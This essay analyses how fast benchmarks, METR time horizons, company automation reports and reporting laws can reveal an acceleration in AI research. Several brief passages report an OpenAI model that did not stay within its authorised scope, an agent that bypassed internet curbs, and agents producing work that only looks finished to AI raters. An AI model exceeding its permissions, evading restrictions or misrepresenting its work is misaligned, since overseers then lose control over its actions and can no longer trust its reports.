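The ECI deals with saturation by putting old and new benchmarks on a common scale, so that new ones can replace old ones. It uses the S-curve formula above, giving every model one capability *C* and every benchmark its own difficulty *D* and steepness α. A program then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

An index can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. Suppose model A has scores on an old benchmark and a newer one, while model B has scores only on the newer one. A's results help establish how much harder the newer benchmark is, so the index can place B on the same scale as models tested only on the old one. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

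Links between benchmarks work best when several models have middling scores on both. ARC-AGI-3 would have been a poor link at launch, because every leading model scored close to zero. An error in a link shifts the index scores of all the models that depend on it by about the same amount, which can look like a one-off jump in progress. Several errors in the same direction could look like an acceleration.

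Epoch AI can add new models to the index quickly because it can combine scores that developers and evaluators already publish. Its page on GPT-6 Astra listed a score of 167 points in September 2026, the month the model was released and about two months before METR's update. However, a model can't enter the index until it has enough benchmark scores, and if it saturates most of the benchmarks, its position depends on the few that are still hard.

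Because the program fits all the values together, adding models or benchmarks can change old scores. OpenAI's o1 model scores 142.3 points in one edition of Epoch AI's table and 142.7 in a later one. The difference equals only about ten days of progress at the recent pace. Larger changes to the set of benchmarks could matter more, so an analyst should recalculate the whole trend with each edition instead of adding the newest score to an old chart.

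Different organisations' versions of the index are even harder to combine. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The 17 percent difference is weak evidence that progress accelerated, because the two series start at different times and OpenAI may use different tests or models.

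### When a revision looks like a change of pace

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the statistical method behind its time horizons. According to METR (2026), the correction reduced recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent but affected earlier models less, so the mistake had made the trend too steep. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to about 12, removing roughly a month of apparent progress. METR had published the higher figure 11 days before the correction.

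Measuring AI progress by how long tasks take humans can also distort its apparent pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. A small improvement in a model can therefore raise its time horizon from three minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement.

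The leading models crossed this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, around the time that METR's trend became steeper, so some of that acceleration may have come from the scale. But the easy stretch can't explain all of it, because the horizon kept growing fast afterward. In METR's January 2026 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of five hours and 20 minutes, which is a doubling every 3.7 months.

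The software around a model can affect its score as much as the model itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness, the program that passes information between the model and the puzzles. On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation measured 99.9 percent with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Both results are useful, since people can use AI systems with such features. But anyone comparing July's 30 percent with September's 99.9 percent would mistake the effect of a new harness for six weeks of progress in models.

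A ceiling has the opposite effect and can hide a real acceleration. METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. If the true value was 16 hours, the horizon had grown to about two and a half times that by the release of Astra, whose horizon is about 40 hours. If it was already 40 hours, as Todd expected, the horizon did not grow between the two models. The old set of tasks could not distinguish between these cases, which imply very different rates of progress.

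### A check before relying on an indicator

The most useful check is how much room is left above the best score. For a time horizon, a reader can divide the longest task length that can be measured reliably by the best model's horizon, then count the doublings in that ratio. Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours and 20 minutes was 1.6 doublings below METR's 16-hour limit. At one doubling every three to four months from the model's release in November 2025, models would reach the limit between April and June 2026. METR announced the limit on 8 May.

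An indicator's remaining room should last at least as long as the detection delay at the faster pace it is supposed to catch. If progress had sped up to one doubling every two months, the 1.6 doublings of room in METR's January tasks would have lasted about three months. A typical detection delay is 3.7 months even with the smaller noise assumed for the ECI, so the tasks already had too little room to establish such an acceleration when they came out. For percentage scores, readers should also check how many hard items are left and whether any are faulty.

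The date of the last model added also matters, because a website may have been edited yesterday while its newest measurement is several months old. Just before METR's November update, the last horizon on its chart came from the March evaluation of Mythos Preview. At a four-month doubling time, the true value could have grown about fourfold by November. Evaluators may leave a model off a chart because they haven't tested it or don't trust the result, so its absence doesn't mean it performed badly.

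Scores are comparable only if the tasks, scoring rules and harness are the same, or if the publisher has measured some models under both versions. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, gave the leading models 53 points on version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index in early September 2026, and 58 later that month. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports scores around 62 in November, by which time the index had reached version 5.0.1. The rise from 58 to 62 can't show how fast models improved unless Artificial Analysis also scored the September models on the new version.

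## Model release dates and the models used before release

Evaluators can score a model only once they can use it, usually after the company releases it. Epoch AI could recalculate the ECI daily, but the best score would barely change until a better model came out. The time between releases is therefore the shortest update interval *C* that a public capability measure can have. Following several measures doesn't shorten this interval, because they all depend on the same model releases.

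### How often a better model comes out

Epoch AI has identified which model led its index on each day since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about a third in seven weeks and by three quarters in 98 days. If it doubles every month, it triples in seven weeks and grows more than ninefold in 98 days.

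The count depends on tiny differences, because Epoch AI treats any higher score as a change of leader. GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead in April 2026 with 161.29 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 in June, and another third of a point would have made it the next leader. The confidence intervals of both scores are more than ten points wide.

The seven-week interval is also for the whole industry, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes the short leads partly to fiercer competition. If one company speeds up, the change shows only in its own models, which take the lead less often. The table lists Anthropic's main models from Claude Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2, the newest one in Anthropic's *Announcements* in mid-November 2026. It omits some smaller models, such as Haiku 5.5.

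| Model | Date | Days since the previous model | Epoch AI's ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – | 149.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 155.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | 12 | 153.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | 7 April | 49 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 9 | 156.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 | 158.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 12 | 161.0 |
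| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 21 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | by 24 July | about 24 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | about 39 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 48 | – |

A new model came out every 32 days on average, but Anthropic's top product line advanced only about every ten weeks. Its successive models were Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and, from June, three Fable models, released at intervals of 73, 61, 63, 84 and 69 days. These intervals hardly changed during a year in which, by METR's estimate, the company's pace of progress roughly doubled. The extra progress came from larger steps between models, so a count of releases would not have shown it.

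### Product tiers and minor versions

Many of the shorter intervals in the table don't reflect a new measurement of the best Anthropic can do. Sonnet 5 came out a month after Opus 4.8 and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), performs close to it at a lower price, so it didn't raise the top score. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), so counting both would give an interval of zero days. Fable's stricter safeguards could also lower its score on a cybersecurity test.

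Opus 5.5 is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it "the new leading model", but also says that it matches Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5, which suggests another cheaper model.

The rate of progress varies widely when calculated from one release to the next. Epoch AI's scores imply a rate of 30 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, then 4 to Opus 4.7, 17 to Opus 4.8, and 83 to Fable 5, which came out 12 days after Opus 4.8 and belongs to a higher tier. The rate over the whole period was 21 points a year. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.7 points more than the ordinary GPT-5.5, released the same day, a gap equal to about two months of progress at the usual rate. If a company offers a Pro version with one release but not the next, its progress will seem to speed up and then slow down.

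It is safer to take a company's best model on each date and fit a line through several of these models, but this leaves fewer readings. An analyst who needs three readings to confirm a change at one company has to wait about seven months.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in two months

AI capabilities can change a lot between two readings of an indicator. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6, and the company's internal version of the ECI showed a large jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post from that spring, converts the jump into doublings of METR's time horizon.

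The conversion starts from slopes that Anthropic published. With a break at Opus 4.6, the company's index rose by 15.7 points a year before the break and 67.4 after it, or 4.28 times as fast. Two months at that speed equal about 8.6 months at the old one. The 50 percent time horizon had been doubling roughly every three months, so 8.6 months contain about 2.86 doublings. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and

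$12 \times 2^{2.86} \approx 87$ hours,

or more than two working weeks.

The result depends heavily on the speed-up of 4.28 times, and the slope after the break rests on a single new model. When Anthropic put the break one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the speed-up was only 1.86 times. The slope also doesn't match the scores. At 67.4 points a year, the index would have gained 11 points in two months, but the blogger read a gain of about eight from Anthropic's chart and about seven from a later version of it. Eight points are about six months of progress at the old pace, which gives two doublings and a horizon of 48 hours. Seven points, at the rougher rate of five points per doubling, give 32 hours. Estimates of the horizon after the same jump therefore range from 32 to 87 hours.

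The conversion also assumes that the index and the time horizon keep rising together at levels where nobody had measured both. Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks, and the company may have worked harder to improve its scores on those than on outside benchmarks.

METR's measurements support the lower values. For the early version of Mythos Preview, the 95 percent interval for the 50 percent horizon was 8.5 to 55 hours, which excludes 87 hours. The 80 percent horizon rose from 1 hour and 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 3 hours and 6 minutes for this early version, or 1.4 doublings. The finished model may have been better. But even 1.4 doublings would take more than five months at a four-month doubling time, and these took about two months.

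The blog post also calculates that if the horizon kept doubling every month from 87 hours, by the end of 2026 AI systems could do tasks that take a person more than five years. Its author thought this unlikely and suspected that Mythos Preview was an outlier. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and fit the old trend, but because it belonged to a lower tier and came so soon, it is weak evidence about whether Mythos had sped up Anthropic's research. In November, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's new tasks, less than half the estimate that the conversion had produced for Mythos Preview seven months earlier.

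The public index showed no jump. Epoch AI had no official score for Mythos Preview when Todd wrote that spring, and its later table lists an early version without a score. Anthropic's best score on Epoch AI's scale rose from 155.6 in February to 161.0 in June, or 16 points a year, which is the normal pace. Outside estimates had also put Mythos on trend, but nobody could check them without an official score.

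### Models that only the company can use

AI companies have a model's abilities before they release it, so release dates are a late indicator of progress. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop on automated AI research, with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that companies often use new models for their own research before the public gets them. One employee of an AI company said he had used internal tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

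Toner and colleagues don't say how long companies use models before release, and the available dates give only minimum gaps or rough bounds:

- **OpenAI:** Epoch AI's table dates the publication of o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The released version may have differed from the first one.
- **Anthropic:** METR tested an early Mythos Preview in March 2026, at least ten weeks before Fable 5 gave the general public a model of that class. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report also covered three unreleased models, the oldest of which had finished training in July, more than three months earlier.
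- **Google DeepMind:** Epoch AI's table lists its AI co-mathematician, published in May 2026, as unreleased and without a score.

None of these dates shows when staff began to use a model for research. A gap of about three months is plausible for some models, but there is too little evidence to call it typical.

If the gap is three months, a score published on release day already has a reporting delay *L* of three months. With ten weeks between releases, the score is more than five months out of date by the time the next one replaces it, which is longer than the delay ever gets for the quarterly indicator in the earlier tables. By then, hidden growth reaches a factor of 2.5 if the doubling time is four months, and almost 40 if it is one month.

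Unreleased models also affect whether an acceleration can be detected at all. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical document for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But distinguishing a one-time jump from a lasting change of pace takes several measurements after the jump, and in this case Anthropic had the most useful ones.

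Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledges that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies. ETV Bharat reproduced his statement in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Companies can also use a model on a scale that public tests don't cover. According to Anthropic, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), about 1,000 agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem within 30 hours, and a team of agents running an earlier version of Fable 5.2 moved a critical production service to another programming language. A benchmark that gives one agent one task at a time measures little of this kind of work.

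Outsiders can sometimes see the effects of a restricted model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before its public release. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. The increase was a real sign of new ability, but it came about three months after METR had tested the early version. A model used only for AI research inside one company might have no such visible effects until its successor comes out.

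Toner and colleagues propose that companies disclose the gap between their internal and public models, and list this gap among the easiest indicators to collect now. They expect it to matter more as research automation improves, because companies may then keep their best models internal for longer.

### When a company holds a model back

A constant gap makes public measures late but leaves the slope of the trend correct. A growing gap makes progress look slower than it is. If *g* is the gap in months and *g*′ is how much it lengthens per month, then

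$\text{public pace} = \text{internal pace} \times (1 - g')$.

Suppose a company doubles its internal pace but also becomes more cautious, so the gap grows from one month to four over half a year. Then *g*′ is one half, and once the faster work reaches released models, they improve at exactly the old rate. Public indicators won't show the acceleration for as long as the gap keeps growing at that rate, so they will be falsely reassuring even if the company has good reasons to hold its models back.

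If the company releases nothing, the gap grows by a month every month and the public pace falls to zero. OpenAI took a step in this direction in September 2026 when it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A shelved model adds no data to any public measure. The decision alone doesn't show whether staff stopped using the model or whether its successor was delayed.

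A real pause in training is different because the company's best model stops improving. Staff could still use existing models to write code and plan experiments, so research could continue, but it would produce no stronger model until training resumed. OpenAI announced such a pause in the same month. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, it covered other training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models. Public scores stop rising in both cases, so the two measures look the same from outside.

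The next release gives some evidence about whether training paused or continued in secret. After a three-month pause, scores should continue from about the old level, and the whole trend runs three months late. If training continued in secret, the next model can return to the old trend line immediately. At 15 points a year, the two cases differ by less than four points, and with noise of about 2 points, one model's score isn't enough to tell them apart.

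If a company usually releases models four months after it starts using them internally, then releases the next one after only one month, the public index gains three extra months of progress at once. An analyst who doesn't know about the delay could mistake this for an acceleration, perhaps after missing the real one while the company was holding its models back.

By late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. A few months of little change on the public charts would then have looked like the promised slowdown, whether the companies had slowed their training or only their releases. To tell which had happened, outsiders need the dates when training runs stopped and restarted, and scores for the models that staff were using in the meantime.

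## Company reports on automated AI research, and the deadlines set by law and policy

AI companies have started to publish some of this information. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes how the company's researchers used their chips after it tightened security in the summer. Public benchmarks would not have shown the changes it reports. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models, its strongest. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on those models fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, so total use in the workloads that OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

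Benchmarks also can't show how much AI systems speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring this speedup requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published such evidence in autumn 2026, but each measured something different.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI studies the tasks that its researchers give to coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. It uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. The September report covers January to July and leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose over those months, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

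A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives the publication date as 18 November, less than three weeks after the data ended.

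Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35 percent of requests to launch one and 25 percent of requests to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

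These differences can affect the trend because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they moved a third of their requests from writing code for finished models to monitoring training runs, the overall success rate would rise by 18 percentage points even if the agents did not improve. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, which lowers the success rate even as the agents improve. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the increase. Calculating the success rate for a fixed mix of tasks would remove most of this effect, much as a consumer price index tracks a fixed basket of goods.

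OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents. At the company's list prices, the median researcher used about $600 worth of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October, which is about one doubling a month. But computing is an input to research, and some of it may go to work that researchers throw away.

The two reports count agents' working time differently, which makes a trend hard to calculate. The September report gives 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. The November figure, according to Infobae, is 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per *calendar* day. If researchers work five days out of seven, the November figure is equivalent to about eight agent workdays per working day, or 2.6 times the September figure. Comparing the two published numbers without this adjustment gives growth of 1.8 times.

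In interviews, researchers who worked on pretraining (the main training run) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the central ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. A few interviews can't establish a trend, but they cover the part of research that OpenAI's agents had done very little of before. In the September data, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents produced.

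### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale Anthropic uses, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

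Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. It estimated that the share of work at AL4 rose from below 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, and published both figures on 17 September. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above in August, but no measured area had reached AL5.

The company plans to publish the index regularly. It also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. Without earlier values, that number shows the scale of automation but not how fast it is growing.

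### Google's figures and OpenAI's perplexity series

Google published less. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. These findings are compatible because faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up the whole research process if experiments still take as long as before.

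Google also released a chart of agents' success on employees' tasks, similar to OpenAI's, but *The Real World vs the Graphs* notes that it covers only one period. The chart can't show a rate of progress until Google publishes results for a second period.

OpenAI added a different measure in November, the log-perplexity of its base models, which are models that have gone through pretraining but not the later stages. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the token that actually follows:

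$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i)$,

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token in a text it had not seen in training. Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the right token rises from 40 to 47 percent.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68 but says the company doesn't know what they will be. The curve became much steeper in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

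A company can calculate log-perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, without waiting for staff to use the model. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the measure does not capture anything that happens after pretraining. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. The acceleration of 2024 came largely from reasoning models, so this indicator would not have captured it.

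Mowshowitz also notes that scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so scores from different companies are hard to compare. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges it had little held-out text to test on.

| Measure | What it counts | Data period | Published | Reporting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Agents' success on researchers' tasks | January–July 2026 | 6 September | 5 weeks |
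| OpenAI, November | Tasks agents complete on their own | March–October 2026 | 18 November | under 3 weeks |
| Anthropic's index | Share of research work that Claude leads | February and August 2026 | 17 September | under 3 weeks |
| Google's task data | Agents' success on employees' tasks | One period | With Gemini 4 Argon | – |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | Base models' errors in predicting text | GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model | November | – |

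These delays are short compared with those of surveys and efficiency estimates. OpenAI's reports came out 73 days apart, and the July success rates were 3.6 months old when the next ones replaced them. At a four-month doubling time, unreported growth over those 3.6 months would be just under a factor of two.

### From 1 percent to 26 percent in six months

If the share of work that Claude leads was 1 percent in February, it grew 26-fold by August. Since

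$\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$,

that is 4.7 doublings in six months, or one every five to six weeks. Anthropic said "less than 1 percent", so the true number of doublings is higher. From a starting share of 0.5 percent, it would be 5.7, about one every month.

A half-yearly report would show all this growth as two points. Readers couldn't tell whether the share rose steadily or most of the increase came when staff began using Mythos Preview, or whether growth was still speeding up in August. Monthly values would show both, and Anthropic could probably calculate them from the same records.

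A share can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100 percent. Two more doublings from 26 percent would bring it to 104 percent. At the same pace, it would reach 100 percent in less than three months.

The odds, the share of work that Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't, have no such ceiling. They rose from 1:99 to 26:74, a factor of about 35, or 5.1 doublings. If they kept growing at that rate, Claude would lead half the work by late October and 92 percent by the end of February 2027. Half-yearly reports would then show shares of 1, 26 and 92 percent, a 26-fold rise in the first half-year and a 3.6-fold rise in the second, even though the odds grew at the same rate in both.

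This calculation assumes an S-shaped curve, and two readings are too few to check that assumption. If the remaining work is much harder to automate, the share will level off well below 92 percent.

Even a correct forecast of the share wouldn't show the pace of research. The index counts only work that reaches AL4. If much of Anthropic's work was just below that level in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a great deal of it up. The work that AI takes over may also not be the work that limits progress. If programming takes a quarter of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project still takes three quarters as long, so it runs only a third faster.

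### Whether the measures mean the same thing over time

Anthropic and OpenAI use AI systems to rate the work of AI systems. Anthropic acknowledges that this is risky and says there is no standard method for such measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

A rater that is consistently too generous overstates the success rate but should still show a real rise. If its errors grow over time, however, it can show a false rise, which could happen if agents got better at producing work that looks finished. TechRadar reports that assignments agents appear to have completed at OpenAI can contain mistakes that people then have to correct. Suppose the classifier mistook 5 percent of failures for successes in March and 20 percent in October, while agents truly succeeded at 20 percent of tasks in both months. The measured success rate would rise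 from 24 to 36 percent without any real improvement.

Companies also define research differently. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. It says it reached its "research intern" milestone in September, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On Anthropic's scale, such a system could be AL3 or AL4, depending on how closely people supervise it. So when one company reports a success rate of 46 percent and another reports an automation share of 26 percent, readers can't tell from those figures which company is further along.

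Outside evaluators could check the records behind the figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own staff's. If each month they rated a sample of the tasks Claude had rated, without seeing its ratings, they could tell whether its standards had changed.

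Publication is voluntary, which is a more serious weakness for early warning. A company may stop publishing when its figures would reveal too much to competitors, and this is most likely when progress is unusually fast. Pachocki acknowledges that the perplexity data show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, though he thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. OpenAI says it will keep publishing even if the law does not require it, and that the law should require all developers to report such indicators.

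Companies also choose which evidence to include. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) recommended a larger staff survey with more detailed answer options, and asked the company to report evidence that would signal changes earlier.

### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

Naam bases his objection to benchmark trends largely on these company data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and he uses these estimates to calculate the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that agents can complete by a factor of more than 100.

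Part of the gap may come from how METR times its tasks. Its human times come from generally skilled programmers, while a specialist may work up to ten times as fast. A five-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take half an hour for the employee who normally does it. Naam acknowledges that the AI 2027 forecasters knew such a gap could exist, but he finds a larger gap than this difference explains.

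A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would hardly affect measurements of the pace. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months but improve at the same rate. Naam therefore also needs to show that the gap is widening. His evidence is the slow growth of OpenAI's 80 percent horizon from June to October.

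OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. It assumes that success follows the same curve that METR uses, and that the lengths of the two groups of tasks are their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The two success rates for each month then determine the curve, which gives a horizon at any level of success.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
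| 50 percent | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80 percent horizon barely grew, much as Naam says, while the 50 percent horizon doubled every five months, only slightly slower than the four months others find on benchmarks. The two rates differ because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which made the curve flatter. The 80 percent values are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones that determine it. They also don't include Naam's adjustment, so their similarity to his figure for OpenAI may be a coincidence.

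Which horizon matters depends on how easily someone can check the work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 46 percent of tasks, a researcher starts four independent attempts, and a reliable test identifies any correct result. At least one attempt will succeed about 91 percent of the time. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were using at least four agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, though not necessarily on the same task. But attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason, and there may be no reliable test for work that needs judgement. In those cases, Naam's preference for the 80 percent horizon makes sense.

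A slow trend may also reflect changes in what researchers delegate. If they now give their agents vaguer or more ambitious four-hour tasks than they did in June, success rates understate the agents' progress. Naam's adjustment for unclear requests only partly corrects for this, because a clear task can still be harder than last summer's.

Naam is right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to what AI can reliably do inside a company today. His claim that real progress is far slower is less well supported, because the data cover only seven months and the difference he describes appears at one success rate but largely disappears at another. If companies published monthly success rates for every task length, analysts could calculate the horizons at both success rates and see whether they keep diverging.

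### Deadlines for incidents

The law already sets some reporting deadlines in hours or days, but these apply to incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

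New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines according to the harm. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
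| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines would be fast enough even if progress doubled every month. But a company could double its pace of research without a break-in, an injury or a loss of control, and would then have no incident to report.

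### Periodic reports

Periodic reports could show a change of pace, but they are much less frequent. SB 53 requires large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to review their safety framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, so, as with benchmark scores, the public gets this information only when the company releases something.

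SB 53 also covers models before release by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models. These summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer may set another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from California's public records law, so an acceleration described in one would warn state officials but nobody outside government.

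The EU code requires a model report when a company puts a model on the market. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months unless, for instance, the model and its risks have not changed. It must also assess its whole safety framework at least once a year. The model reports go to the European Commission's AI Office.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, sets an interval of three to six months between risk reports. Anthropic publishes these reports but may redact them.

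| Rule | Periodic report | Interval | Requires a measured pace of research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summary of risk from internal use | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | No |
| SB 53 | Review of the safety framework | 1 year | No |
| RAISE Act | Review of the safety framework | 1 year | No |
| EU code | Update on the most capable models | 6 months | No |
| EU code | Assessment of the safety framework | 1 year | No, but the framework includes a forecast |
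| Anthropic's policy | Risk report | 3 to 6 months | In effect, yes |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the harm a model could do, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or evading its developer's control. Faster research could bring these dangers sooner, and a developer may mention it for that reason. But the law doesn't require anyone to measure the pace of research, so a company could meet every quarterly deadline without calculating a doubling time.

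The EU code comes somewhat closer. A company that signs it must estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. If that date moved a year earlier between two versions of the framework, regulators would have good reason to ask why. But the forecast can rest on expert judgement, and the company need not publish how much of its research AI systems do or how quickly that share is growing.

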